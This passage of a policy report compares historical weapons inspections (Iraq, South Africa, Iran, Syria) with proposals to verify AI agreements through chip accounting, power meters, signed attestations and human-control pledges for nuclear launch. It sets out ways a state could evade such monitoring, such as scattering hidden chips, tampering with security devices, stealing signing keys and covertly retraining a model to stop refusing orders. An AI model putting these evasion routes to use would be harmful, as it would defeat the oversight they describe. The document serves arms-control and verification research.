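Iraq had already shown that a country can pass inspections at its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Pauly's 2025 chapter on Iraq, recounts that the country's reactors were under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards when Israel bombed one in June 1981. Saddam Hussein then put more resources into a secret weapons programme and told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. By January 1986 they had separated uranium isotopes, a step towards making bomb fuel. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the IAEA, compared the agency of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". American officials learned how far the programme had gone only after the 1991 Gulf War.

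In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Economic sanctions would stay in place until inspectors confirmed that Iraq had complied. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission, handled the rest. Inspectors wanted declarations of what Iraq had made, access to the sites and supporting documents. In October the Council also demanded open-ended monitoring, which Iraq refused until November 1993. According to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, Iraq refused because it equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions.

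According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam assumed that inspections would be brief and that inspectors would make some visits, certify that the weapons were gone and leave. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw weapons work, advised him to declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew about. Iraq secretly destroyed most of the rest in 1991, along with the records that could have proved the destruction. The CIA concluded in a 2004 review, cited by Pauly, that this left Iraq without convincing proof when it later tried to show that it had complied.

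The missing records mattered because inspectors start with everything a state has made or bought, subtract what they have seen used, stored or destroyed, and ask about the remainder. Suppose a state made 200 bombs and inspectors find the wreckage of 150. The other 50 could be scrap or in a bunker, and without records nobody outside the government can tell which. In November 1995, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Saddam that inspectors had established that Iraq had produced 200 biological bombs, and that now "we must prove that they have been destroyed".

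Some of the evidence that could have shown Iraq was no longer in violation would also have exposed its past violations. For example, Iraq hid its records of using up and destroying Scud missile fuel because they would have revealed that it had made one of the ingredients itself. In May 1995 Kamil was still looking for a way to account for 17 tons of biological material, which Iraq had already destroyed, without admitting that the programme had put such material in warheads.

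That August Kamil fled to Jordan and told inspectors about the warheads and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War. Iraqi officials listed what he knew and then admitted all of it. They locked boxes of documents, computer disks and videotapes in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to disclose the truth while saving face, and concluded that large-scale concealment ended in 1995.

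At the time, the confession made things worse. It revealed things that the UN had not suspected, so Western analysts concluded that Iraq was good at hiding weapons. In the earlier inspection example, the more suspicious rival still had a suspicion of 11.8 per cent after a clean report. If that rival then learns that inspectors have been missing a great deal, and halves its estimate of their success rate to 40 per cent, its suspicion after the same report rises to 28.6 per cent. A state that admits to past concealment therefore weakens all its earlier clean reports.

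### Why Saddam obstructed the inspectors

When no chemical weapons turned up after the 2003 invasion, many people concluded that Saddam had been bluffing. *Beware of Dog*, an article that draws on the FBI's interrogations of Saddam after his capture, argues that he wanted Iran and other enemies to believe he still had them. If so, Iraq faced two standards of proof. A 10 per cent chance that Iraq still had chemical weapons might have been enough to make Iran hesitate, but it would have been too high for a government that wanted to be 95 per cent sure Iraq had disarmed. Saddam could have met both standards only if Iran and the UN had seen different evidence.

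Pauly found little support, and no new evidence, for the idea that Saddam obstructed inspectors to maintain doubt about Iraq's weapons. He worked from Saddam's own recordings of his meetings, which American forces captured in 2003. These are better evidence of Saddam's motives at the time than what he told his captors afterwards. In the recordings, Saddam and his advisers discuss how to get the sanctions lifted. Shortly before the break with the inspectors in 1998, Saddam assured his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw". Pauly accepts that for a short time after the Gulf War Saddam wanted to keep the option of rebuilding his programmes. Doubt about Iraq's weapons may also have deterred Iran without anyone in Baghdad having planned it.

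Pauly argues instead that Iraq feared the consequences of confessing. Aziz thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. Each new admission would also embarrass France and Russia, which were more willing than Washington to relax the sanctions. This is an example of the assurance dilemma, since Iraq expected to suffer for complying. Iraq usually admitted something once inspectors showed that they already knew it. In 1991, for instance, it acknowledged a planned uranium enrichment plant after inspectors presented their evidence. Pauly therefore recommends, among other remedies, that the threatening state share what it knows, so that the target can confess without revealing anything new.

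Saddam was also protecting himself. A list of weapons sites could also serve as a list of targets for air strikes. After Kamil's defection, the Special Commission began to investigate how Iraq had hidden things, and asked to enter more military sites and Saddam's palaces. The people who guarded Saddam were in some of these places, so an inspector looking for hidden documents might learn how to find him. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off. Self-protection explains Iraq's behavior better in the late 1990s than in 1991, when Iraqi officials were mainly covering up what they had built.

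### When proof would not have been enough

By 1997 it was doubtful that any proof would have ended the sanctions. That March, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that Washington disagreed with countries that wanted to lift them if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made it US policy to seek the overthrow of Saddam's government. Saddam gave his advisers a choice between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them, and Pauly takes his chapter's title from that choice.

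Suppose sanctions do Iraq 50 units of harm and inspections do it 5. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance that it will get the sanctions lifted is above 10 per cent. Saddam complained that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the demands in about three years, and that the last 5 per cent might take another ten years without any result. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. The inspectors left in December, and American and British air strikes began the next day. Saddam had expected bombing and preferred it to further compliance.

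The inspectors had achieved more than this ending suggests. New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* argues that by 1997 they had found Iraq's banned weapons and overseen their destruction. Pauly gives more of the credit to Iraq, which secretly destroyed its own stocks. In both accounts the weapons were gone by 1997, but Washington did not believe it.

Inspectors returned in late 2002, after the Security Council passed a new resolution. Pauly concedes that his theory fails here, because Iraq let them in even though its leaders had little hope of relief. Hans Blix, who led the new inspections, remembered the Iraqis' efforts to find evidence and witnesses as "almost frantic". The inspectors came to focus mainly on two kinds of missile that exceeded the permitted range by 30 kilometres. President George W. Bush had said in April 2002 that he had decided Saddam had to go, and in March 2003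 he said privately that American troops would enter Iraq even if Saddam left.

Iraq is therefore weaker evidence for the argument from logic than it first appears. In the early 1990s Iraq failed to prove absence largely because it had lied and destroyed its records. From about 1997 the United States tied the punishment to Saddam himself, so no inspection could have ended it. The strongest evidence for the argument comes from the years between, when Iraq had stopped hiding things on a large scale and wanted to be believed, but still could not account for what it had destroyed.

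### South Africa kept the uranium

South Africa had also taken its weapons apart in secret. It dismantled its six nuclear bombs before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk did not admit that they had existed until March 1993. The government had shredded much of the paperwork on the bombs, so inspectors were missing records, as they had been in Iraq.

But the highly enriched uranium from the bombs still existed, and inspectors could measure it. South Africa also gave them the operating records of the plant that had produced it, so they could estimate how much uranium the plant had made over its lifetime and compare that with what was in storage. It also let them visit sites it had not declared as nuclear facilities. In September 1993, about two years after inspections began, the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that any sensitive parts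 of the weapons programme remained in usable form.

"No indication" is weaker than "none", and any estimate of a plant's past output has a margin of error, but other governments accepted the finding. South Africa was ending apartheid and expected openness to help end its isolation, so it had a reason to confess that Saddam lacked. The uranium made the proof possible, but how much proof other governments required probably depended on politics.

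### Iran and the loss of access

Iran's case shows how quickly confidence fades once inspectors lose access. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA had detailed knowledge of Iran's declared uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to its governing board dated 4 June, puts the total at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began. That included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it.

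A year later the agency could not give the size, composition or location of any of the stockpile. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. In the period before the June report, inspectors reached only the Bushehr power plant, whose three units account for three of the 22. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says inspections at Bushehr continued because Russia insisted on them. At Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex, the agency could only study commercial satellite pictures, which showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance.

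The IAEA's report separates two negative claims. The first is that Iran has not diverted any of the material it declared, which inspectors could check by returning to the declared sites and measuring what is there. The second is that Iran has no undeclared material or activities. To verify this, the agency wants Iran to apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, and the agency says that until Iran resumes, it cannot give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities". That month the agency also lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so it does not know how many Iran has. The agency was therefore already unable to verify the absence of undeclared activities four years before the bombing.

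Inspectors can learn from a declaration that a plant exists and still be unable to inspect it. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors intended to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

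Access improved for a time after Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025. In November, the agency's head told its board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November, the board passed a resolution asking for more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the agreement over the same day. In September 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany asked the board to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. Their joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), complained that the board had been putting this off since June 2025 to give Iran more time.

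Iran's explanation fits Pauly's account of targets that expect punishment even if they comply. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) quotes a letter in which Iran refused to discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also worried that information given to inspectors would leak. It had some reason to fear attack. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

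But fear of these attacks cannot fully explain Iran's lack of cooperation. Iran had restricted inspections in 2021, and in June 2025, the day before the first bombs fell, the board found that it had been failing to cooperate over undeclared material since 2019. We also cannot yet know whether Washington would accept good evidence, because Iran has not supplied it. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting in November 2026.

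### Syria's missing bombs

Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013, declared a stockpile and handed it over for destruction under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its declaration left weapons out, but anyone who relied on it alone would have seen a country disarming.

Then Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor invited inspectors to help deal with what was left. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, announced in a speech (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria had not destroyed any such weapons since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In late November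 the Syrian state news agency reported the destruction of a first chemical missile. Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) gives the government's account.

Assad's declaration was false, so nobody was refusing good proof from him. The new government can admit to the weapons more easily because the people it overthrew were responsible for them. But its discoveries create the same problem as the boxes on the chicken farm. Finding 42 bombs proves that the old declaration was incomplete and that such a stock can stay hidden from inspectors for a decade, but it leaves open how many more there are.

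### What changes when the weapon is software

The best evidence in all four countries relied on the weapons and materials being physical. Nobody can copy a kilogram of uranium, so if inspectors know that a country had 440.9 kg and they find 440.9 kg, none of it is in a hidden bomb. If they watch a crew destroy a chemical weapon, the country has one fewer. But a government could delete a dangerous AI model in front of inspectors and still have a copy that an engineer saved earlier, so watching even a hundred deletions would not prove that the model was gone.

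Inspectors can also recover from a gap in uranium inspections. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month that a state starts moving material from a declared store to a secret plant. After 17 months without inspections, roughly the time from the first attacks on Iran to November 2026, the chance that it has done so is about 29 per cent. If inspectors then return and find the whole stock in place, they can rule that out. With a model, they could never rule out a copy made during the gap, because someone could have copied it in an afternoon and left the original unchanged.

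Physical work is also hard to clean up. To conceal its work at Rashdiya, a laboratory for uranium centrifuges, Iraq stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica free of detectable uranium. Deleting a copy of a model takes far less effort. The deletion may leave traces in computer logs, but the owner usually controls them. In South Africa, leftover material and production records confirmed each other, but a similar check could work for software only through the chips it runs on.

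Evidence from people does carry over to AI projects. Inspectors learned about Iraq's biological warheads because Kamil defected, and about Syria's bombs because the government changed. A secret AI project also needs people who know about it, and some of them may talk. But a rival cannot count on a defection, and hearing nothing is poor evidence that no small team exists.

The fear of being punished for confessing also carries over to software, which may make it worse. Suppose a state secretly trained a forbidden model, has since deleted every copy and now wants to be believed. If it confesses, its rivals learn that it can hide a model from them, and it has no physical remains to show that the model is gone. If it stays silent and they find out later, it will be in Iraq's position after Kamil's defection. Rivals could make confession safer by promising in advance not to punish past violations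 that a state discloses itself, but that promise is also a commitment to restraint, and the state would have to decide whether to believe it.

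## Whether monitoring AI hardware can rule out a hidden system

A government can easily copy an AI model, but not the chips it runs on, so most proposals for checking AI agreements start with the hardware. Inspectors would try to account for nearly all the world's AI chips and work out how much computing power was left over for anything secret.

### Why inspectors start with chips

Developing AI takes computing power, data and algorithms. Harack and colleagues consider computing power the easiest of these to control because chips are physical objects. Baker and colleagues consider chips more suitable for inspectors to track than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms and stored data, which take up so little space that a state could easily hide them.

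Very few companies can make AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count new AI chips as they are made.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI used public information to match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this count, think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. But identifying a chip's owner does not reveal its location. Epoch AI had found the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

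Inspectors could also search for secret data centres in satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program for this that recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Nobody can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is trying to hide it. Such a site would more likely be underground or disguised as a factory than underwater, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*.

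For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends tracking the chips themselves. If inspectors have followed a chip from the factory, its owner cannot move it to a secret site of any size without leaving a gap in the inspectors' records.

### Six ways of checking

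Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could both check declared computers and search for hidden ones, so a cheat would have to get past all six. The table gives their 2025 estimates of how ready each was.

| Layer | Checks on declared computers | Search for hidden computers | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Locks stop chips from doing forbidden work anywhere | Current chips are probably too easy to hack |
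| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips | Inspectors track chips from factory to scrapyard, or lock whole servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers rerun samples of declared work | Same as for network taps | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report false declarations | Staff report secret sites | Ready to use, but effectiveness unclear |
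| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about declared work | Inspectors question staff about secret work | Simple and familiar, but effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for signs of false declarations | Agencies look for secret sites | Already in use elsewhere, but effectiveness unclear |

The three technical layers are useful mainly for declared computers, because inspectors cannot attach a meter or a network tap to a building they have not found. To catch hidden computers, these layers depend on tracking or locking chips. Baker and colleagues point out that locks help only after someone has found the chip factories and dealt with older chips that have no lock.

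Locks would also have to withstand a government trying to break them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module made by Intel, despite its high security certification. If the AI chips in use have flaws that nobody can repair, they would have to be replaced, and replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The layers that rely on people are the quickest to set up, and they work on hidden sites as well as declared ones. OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model lists 287 contributors. If a secret project had as many members, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. With 20 members, it would be about 18 per cent.

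AI itself may shrink these teams. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement to halt the technology takes effect. Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. One model is the American programme that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report securities fraud. Another option is a surprise inspection like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member countries have no right to refuse these inspections, but no country has ever demanded one.

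The MIRI report relies more on letting inspectors into buildings. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the technical methods need years of research, but they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This would quickly produce a good list of declared chips, but whistleblowers and spies are better suited to finding undeclared ones.

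### Measuring power from outside

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's electricity supply to test whether power meters could work against an operator who is trying to cheat. Training a large model makes power use rise and fall about once a second, and their method looks for that rhythm.

When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Against the best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found, it still caught at least 87 per cent of runs over a day. In small-scale training, an operator using the disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to get the same result. The researchers caution that other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm, and that they used simulated data.

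In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on Nvidia chips to estimate how much hidden work inspectors could miss when monitoring power use. With power readings alone, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. With the strictest additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work, that figure fell to about 6 per cent.

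Power meters can therefore help show what sort of work a known data centre is doing, but on their own they are much less useful for showing that it did nothing else. Network taps are at an earlier stage of development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* offers only a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic.

### What a signed record proves

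The most precise evidence about a declared computer is an attestation, a digitally signed record that a particular chip ran particular code. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot allows it to load only approved system software. That software calculates a short fingerprint of the code and data the chip is using, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

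The fingerprint does not reveal the code. Harack and colleagues propose that states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre where a rival could test the code without seeing it. The owner would load the code and data there. Computers would check both against the fingerprint and run the rival's tests, and only the results would leave the building.

All of this depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracted it could sign false records on another computer. Scher and Thiergart see the same weakness in a method for proving where a chip is. The chip answers messages from servers around the world, and the servers time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives a thousandth of a second after a server sends its message must come from within 150 kilometres of that server, but any computer within that distance that has the chip's key could have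 sent it.

Even a genuine record covers only the chip that signed it. If records show that 100 missile-control computers are each running a program that will not launch a first strike, a rival would not notice the lack of a record from a 101st computer it didn't know existed.

Knowing which large AI model is running also does not establish how it will behave. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

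### From signed records to a limited negative claim

The 2025 paper on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees argues that a complete set of records can still support a limited negative claim within a known data centre. The guarantees would come from a secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

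Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In 30 days they can do 300,000 chip-days of work, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. Signed records account for 290,000 chip-days, and inspectors confirm that chips were switched off for another 4,000. That leaves 6,000 chip-days unaccounted for. A banned training run that needs 50,000 chip-days cannot have taken place there that month, but one that needs 5,000 could have.

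Baker and colleagues think a secure enough chip could record everything it does and prevent its owner from deleting entries. Without that protection, the records would show only what the owner chose to keep, and many more chip-days could be missing than appear to be.

The same calculation applies to the whole world. Suppose there are 1 million AI chips, a treaty bans any training run that needs 10 million chip-days, and inspectors have accounted for all but 50,000 chips. If one state secretly holds all of these, it can finish the banned run in 200 days, so the accounting only rules out a secret run that finishes sooner.

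Those 200 days help only if inspectors learn of the project before the run ends. If whistleblowers and intelligence agencies have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering it, they have about a 50 per cent chance of doing so in time. If inspectors can reduce the number of missing chips to 10,000, the run takes 1,000 days and the chance of discovery rises to 97 per cent. But a smaller project is probably harder to find. If the monthly chance falls to 3 per cent, the overall chance is 63 per cent, which is still higher than the 50 per cent for the shorter run.

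This calculation assumes that inspectors know exactly what the other 950,000 chips are doing. In tests on real chips, the lowest figure Kimpson and colleagues reached for hidden work that could be overlooked was 6 per cent of capacity. If inspectors could overlook that much across the 950,000 chips, the state could have the equivalent of another 57,000. Together with the 50,000 missing chips, these could finish the run in about 93 days. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a cheat could combine small violations in this way.

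But if a single state held all of the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for, it could finish the run in the example in ten days. That is an extreme case, since the chips probably have many owners and intelligence agencies may know more about them than the public does.

The result also depends on how large a run the treaty allows. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If 10 million chip-days correspond to the highest limit, the lowest corresponds to 10,000 chip-days, which the 50,000 missing chips could complete in under five hours. As algorithms improve, developers will need less computing power to build a model of a given ability, so a treaty would have to lower its limit to keep banning equally dangerous models.

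### Scattered chips and secret factories

The missing chips do not all have to be in one place. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. A state could then divide its 50,000 hidden chips among fifty sites, each with as much cooling equipment as a supermarket. If coordinating the sites wasted a fifth of the chips' time, the training run would take 250 days instead of 200.

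Scattering the chips hides them from satellites but does not affect a count of the chips, which is one of the main reasons Scher and Thiergart give for tracking them. They also suggest that inspectors could keep declared chips from joining a scattered training run by limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions but could not exchange the much larger amounts of data needed for training.

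A secret factory would be a more serious problem, because it would make the inspectors' total wrong. A state that started with 50,000 hidden chips and secretly made 5,000 more each month could finish the banned run in about 158 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can secretly make leading AI chips today, because the factories are too large and complex, and expect this to remain true in the coming years. Secret production would become easier if less advanced chips were enough for a violation, but even then a chip factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

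Existing chips are the more immediate gap. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a state could stockpile chips that have no security device and build a secret cluster from them. Inspectors who started by monitoring factories would have missed every chip made before they arrived. Consumer graphics cards are another gap, because the most powerful are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. Tracking them would mean keeping records on computers in people's homes.

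### Systems too small to count

Chip accounting works best against violations that need a lot of chips. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, such as training a frontier model. Running a stolen copy of that model takes far fewer chips.

Suppose one copy needs 16 chips. To rule out a hidden copy, inspectors could lose track of at most 15 chips worldwide. The table compares this with the banned training run, assuming inspectors want to stop a state from finishing it within a year.

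| Hidden activity | Hardware needed | Share of 1 million AI chips that inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|
| Banned training run, finished within a year | About 27,400 AI chips | 97.3% |
| One copy of a stolen model | 16 AI chips | 99.9985% |
| A simple launch rule | One ordinary computer | No share is enough |

A simple launch rule, such as a program that fires missiles when a sensor reading passes a certain level, needs no AI chips. The Soviet Union had the Dead Hand on duty in 1985, long before anyone made chips for AI, so even a perfect register of AI chips would not rule out a modern version of it.

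Random testing is also likely to miss small violations. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors closely examine one in every thousand of the security devices that would accompany AI chips. If a state tampers with ten devices, inspectors have about a 1 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. The chance rises to 63 per cent if it tampers with 1,000, and above 99 per cent if it tampers with 5,000. A state would have to tamper with many devices to break a rule on training, but perhaps only one to smuggle out a powerful model.

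Some AI research also needs few chips. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers a cluster that size effectively undetectable. Testing whether an idea works in a very large model takes many more chips, so a secret team might invent a better method without being able to confirm that it works at that scale.

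Altering a model that inspectors have already checked also takes little compute. Suppose retraining it to stop refusing certain orders takes 1,000 chip-days, one ten-thousandth of the banned run. Fifty hidden chips could do this in 20 days. A careful cheat would then run the altered model on hidden chips too, because running it on declared chips would change the fingerprint in their records, and inspectors could notice.

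One remedy is to keep the model in the data centre where developers trained it. Scher and Thiergart propose strong security around the model's weights and close monitoring of everything the data centre does with them. This could work for a new model that inspectors have watched since its training began. For an older model, they would first have to show that nobody had already copied it.

A reliable count of chips can reassure a rival that fears a secret training run, but it will do little to reassure one that fears a secret system able to launch existing weapons.

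### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues judged how well states could verify six examples of AI agreements, both in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
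| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the agreements that states could already verify involve giving something. If a state promises chips to a joint project, its partners can count the chips it delivers. Sharing is politically limited because the recipient might later use the knowledge or the chips against the sender. The recipient would have to promise not to, and that promise is hard to prove because it is a claim about what the recipient will not do.

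The conclusion about data centres is encouraging because Harack and colleagues reached it under pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and scattered training. They think engineers might build and install separate monitoring devices after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new security features inside the chips would take years to spread. But their plan relies on satellites and intelligence agencies to catch a state that leaves a site out of its declaration, so the conclusion is strongest for data centres that inspectors know about.

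Weapons are harder to monitor than data centres because they move around and their owners have strong reasons to keep them secret. Inspectors can leave a meter on a data centre's power supply, but they cannot easily follow a drone or a missile launcher into battle.

A lock that prevents a missile force from striking first is part of a weapon, so its owner would have to prove what the lock does without helping an enemy defeat the missiles. Harack and colleagues expect the prospects for such proof to improve only from "very limited" to "limited", even with five years of serious effort.

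## Which AI-held commitments states can realistically make

A state that cannot fully prove its restraint can still make a narrower promise that rivals can check, or arrange to lose something valuable if it attacks. Governments have so far done little of either with AI. Most nuclear powers have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but that is an easy promise to make, and other states would struggle to check it.

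### Pledges of human control

All five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. The table gives the main statements by nuclear-armed states, as recorded in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022 | Whatever use Britain makes of AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
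| United States, United Kingdom and France | August 2022 | People will control "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China | November 2024 | Both leaders affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| China | November 2025 | People must bear ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons must be under human control |
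| India | February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Russia | Spring 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| United States | May 2026 | "In all cases", a human will be in the loop when the president decides to start or end nuclear use |

Russia was the last of the five to make the statement, which appears in a Russian report. According to *Messages from Moscow* (2026), Strategic Simplicity's commentary on that report, Russia does not seem to have said this before. In December 2024 it had called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but it objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. Pakistan has said it supports the principle. The fact sheet lists no statement from Israel or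 North Korea.

The 2022 statement by the United States, Britain and France covers both the decision and the information that leads to it, so it would apply to an AI system that warns the president of incoming missiles. The American and Chinese leaders spoke only of the decision, so a president who launched because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still have kept their promise.

It is also unclear when the human decision has to happen. Under the Pentagon's definition, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot engage a target until someone has selected and authorised it. A person who can stop the weapon but does not have to approve its targets is only "on the loop". Suppose a leader picks the targets, approves retaliation in advance and switches on a machine that fires when it detects nuclear explosions. The leader has made a decision, but nobody makes one after the attack.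 *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that states have yet to define which actions must remain under human oversight.

None of these statements is a binding treaty. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments readily disavow letting an algorithm launch a nuclear weapon but have not formally renounced it. The declaration from a 2024 summit in Seoul called for human control over nuclear use, but it had no legal force and China did not sign it, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

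In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies under which AI in their command systems would never start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. Russia and other nuclear powers opposed the resolution, although several had already promised something similar. At a UN conference a year later, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

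### What a rival can check

A rival can confirm that a government made a promise and watch whether later governments repeat it. Joe Biden's administration made the American promise in 2022, and Donald Trump's repeated it in 2026. This is modest evidence against the worry that each new leader will bring new intentions.

But a rival cannot see from the outside how a launch system works. Even if every nuclear state made such a declaration, there would be "no simple way to verify" it, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. An inspection might not help much either. Under the 1980s proposal that Podvig describes, the Soviet Dead Hand would have become automatic only at times of high tension. An inspector who came in a calm month would have found duty officers in the bunker and might have concluded that the system always depended on them.

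A physical gap is easier to check than a rule in software. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) proposes that AI systems used for early warning should have no physical connection to the systems that can order a launch. An inspector could look for a cable between the two at any one command post. Ruling out a connection elsewhere would be much harder, because that again requires checking every possible route to a launch.

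Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches can be believable even without inspections, because governments have their own reasons to keep them. An accidental launch would be a disaster for the country that made it, and leaders dislike giving up control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that states manage the risks through self-imposed limits and warns that international restrictions on AI are hard to verify. The pledge is least believable from a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders, as the Soviet Union did, because such a government has the most to gain from a machine that can fire without them.

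### Human control rules out some machines

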